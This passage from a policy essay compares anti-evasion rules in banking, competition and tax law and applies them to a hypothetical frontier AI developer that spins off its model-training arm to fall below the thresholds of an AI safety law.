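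An earlier case under the banking law resembles General Electric's. In 1966 Congress extended the Act to the Alfred I. duPont trust, which owned many Florida banks and a railway. The trust sold its stake in the banks and kept the railway, as Omarova and Tahyar recount. The sale let the trust avoid regulation, but it also separated banking from other business, one of the law's main aims.

A useful test of a reorganisation is whether it changes the danger or benefit that legislators cared about, or only the fact they chose to measure. The same transaction can pass under one AI law and fail under another. If Microsoft sold its model business to its own shareholders, it would be doing what Senator Sanders's separation rule requires. Under a safety law, the sale by itself would not reduce the danger, because the same people would be training the same models.

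General Electric could not have escaped by changing one contract term, because the council had to consider ten factors, including the company's debts, its links to other large firms and its importance as a lender. A broad test like this is harder to evade, but companies can't be sure what changes would be enough. The Bipartisan Policy Center noted after the 2016 decision that it was hard to tell whether another company would need to do as much as General Electric had.

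### Counter-rules and their costs

Legislators have found several ways to stop companies from changing only the measured fact.

**Counting affiliates together.** The 1987 banking law defines an affiliate in almost the same words as SB 53, but applies the definition to activities instead of revenue. Some industrial loan companies lose their exemption if they take up new activities "directly, indirectly, or through an affiliate". Any affiliate rule depends on control, so a company can avoid it by designing a stake that falls just short of control. The rule can also burden a subsidiary that has nothing to do with the activity.

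Under the banking statute, a company controls a bank if it has 25 per cent of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find control in fact if, after offering a hearing, it decides that the company "directly or indirectly exercises a controlling influence". For decades investors had to guess what that meant from individual decisions. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has published presumptions. For example, it presumes control if an investor has 15 per cent of a company's votes and dealings between the two account for at least 2 per cent of that company's revenue or expenses. An investor can try to rebut the presumption, but this takes time and legal work.

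Congress passed the 1987 law in August but used 5 March as the cut-off, so that nobody could gain by buying a nonbank bank while the bill was pending. A company that had bought one after the cut-off had to "immediately come into compliance". Other rules use a look-back period that moves forward with time. The Federal Reserve presumes that a company still controls a business it controlled within the past two years if it keeps at least 15 per cent of any class of voting shares. Look-back rules are easy to apply, but they also affect companies that sold for ordinary reasons, and a company can avoid a moving look-back by waiting until the period ends.

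The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service, such as a search engine or app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 bans companies from splitting their services by "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get below these thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper.

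Deciding what was one service to begin with is difficult. In 2023 Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone browser was large enough to meet the thresholds, but the Commission treated them as one. Article 13 also applies only to splits made "in order to circumvent" the thresholds, so a company with a good commercial reason for a split has a defence.

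Some laws test a company's purpose. In American tax law, where the courts' "economic substance" doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if it "changes in a meaningful way" the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a "substantial purpose" for it, in each case apart from federal income tax. The Dodd-Frank Act has a more specific test. If a company "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" the rules, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can put its financial activities under Federal Reserve supervision, even if they make up less than 85 per cent of its business.

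It is hard to prove that a company restructured to avoid a legal definition, because officials need internal documents and witnesses, and large reorganisations nearly always have several motives. The nonbank bank cases also suggest that a vague power to prevent evasion won't help if the statute precisely defines which companies it covers. Legislators would have to state in the statute that the regulator may treat an evading company as though it met the definition.

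A regulator can also designate specific companies, as the US Financial Stability Oversight Council did with GE Capital. The European Commission can designate a gatekeeper after an investigation even when the numerical thresholds aren't met. It did this with Apple's iPadOS in 2024, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which led to its preliminary view on Azure. This kind of rule is the hardest to plan around because there is no fixed number to stay below.

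It also gives officials the most discretion, and companies sue over their decisions. MetLife, an insurer that the American council designated in 2014, persuaded a federal judge to overturn the designation in March 2016, partly because the council hadn't weighed the costs to the company. The government appealed, then dropped the case under a new administration. By October 2018, none of the four companies designated under this power was still covered.

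### Applying the rules to an AI reorganisation

Suppose a law applies to any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A platform that meets both tests moves its researchers into a new company, ModelCo. The platform keeps 24 per cent of the votes and one of five board seats, and investment funds hold the rest. It pays ModelCo $400 million a year for an exclusive licence, which includes a copy of the model's weights and the right to change them. It also supplies $4 billion of computing a year in return for non-voting shares. ModelCo has no other customers.

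The platform no longer trains models, and ModelCo's revenue is below $500 million. Without a rule to prevent this, neither company is covered, even though the same researchers are training the same models on the same machines.

| Counter-rule | Likely result | The platform's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates, with control meaning most of the votes or board seats | ModelCo stays outside | None needed |
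| Control in fact, with the Federal Reserve's presumptions | The platform's revenue counts, so ModelCo is covered | The other investors and directors make the decisions |
| Two-year look-back | ModelCo is covered for two years | None until the period ends |
| Ban on splitting | Probably covered | The platform wanted outside investors to share the cost |
| Test of purpose | Uncertain | Researchers wanted shares in a company of their own |
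| Designation | Covered once the regulator acts | The regulator misjudged the risk or ignored the cost |

The presumptions matter most here. ModelCo gets all its revenue from the platform, far above the 2 per cent threshold for an investor with 15 per cent of the votes. But the platform could cut its votes to 4 per cent and rely on its contracts. Neither the 15 per cent presumption nor the look-back would then apply, and the regulator would have to prove a controlling influence from the licence and the computing supply. The British competition authority examined similar ties between Microsoft and OpenAI for more than a year and found influence but not control.

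Even if ModelCo is covered, the platform may have no duties of its own for the copy it changes and releases. The reasoning in the AT&T case supports imposing duties on anyone who can change and release a frontier model, because the platform would then gain little by moving the training elsewhere.

The law should also stop treating the platform as the developer if ModelCo becomes independent in practice, by finding other customers, buying computing from several suppliers and deciding for itself when to release a model. A safety law could then reasonably regulate ModelCo as the developer and the platform only for what it did with the model.

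### Whether evasion would be obvious

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any attempt to split up a frontier developer to be obvious. The nonbank banks were obvious too, since their owners included some of the best-known companies in the country and Sears filed a Supreme Court brief defending them. The Federal Reserve knew what they were doing and had published a rule against it.

The Federal Reserve lacked the legal power to stop these companies, and other parts of the government disagreed with it. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, had given preliminary approval to hundreds of applications. The Justice Department supported the companies in court in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* (1985). Congress acted only after what the Senate Banking Committee (1988) called "a long and bitter struggle" in a letter, and it still let existing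 owners keep their banks.

Having few companies to watch helps a regulator that can name them. The American council's staff met GE Capital repeatedly and reviewed its business every year, which they could not have done for thousands of lenders. Congress can also act against a single company, as it did with the duPont trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan are therefore right that officials would notice a company reorganising and that remedies exist, but those remedies have to be in the statute beforehand.

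Delay would matter more in AI than it did in banking. The Federal Reserve's rule, the lawsuit and the new statute took more than three years from start to finish. The FTC needed more than three years just to establish that it could sue AT&T. DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 within five months of o1's release. At that pace, a developer that obtained a similar delay could train and release several generations of models before a court decided whether the law applied to it.
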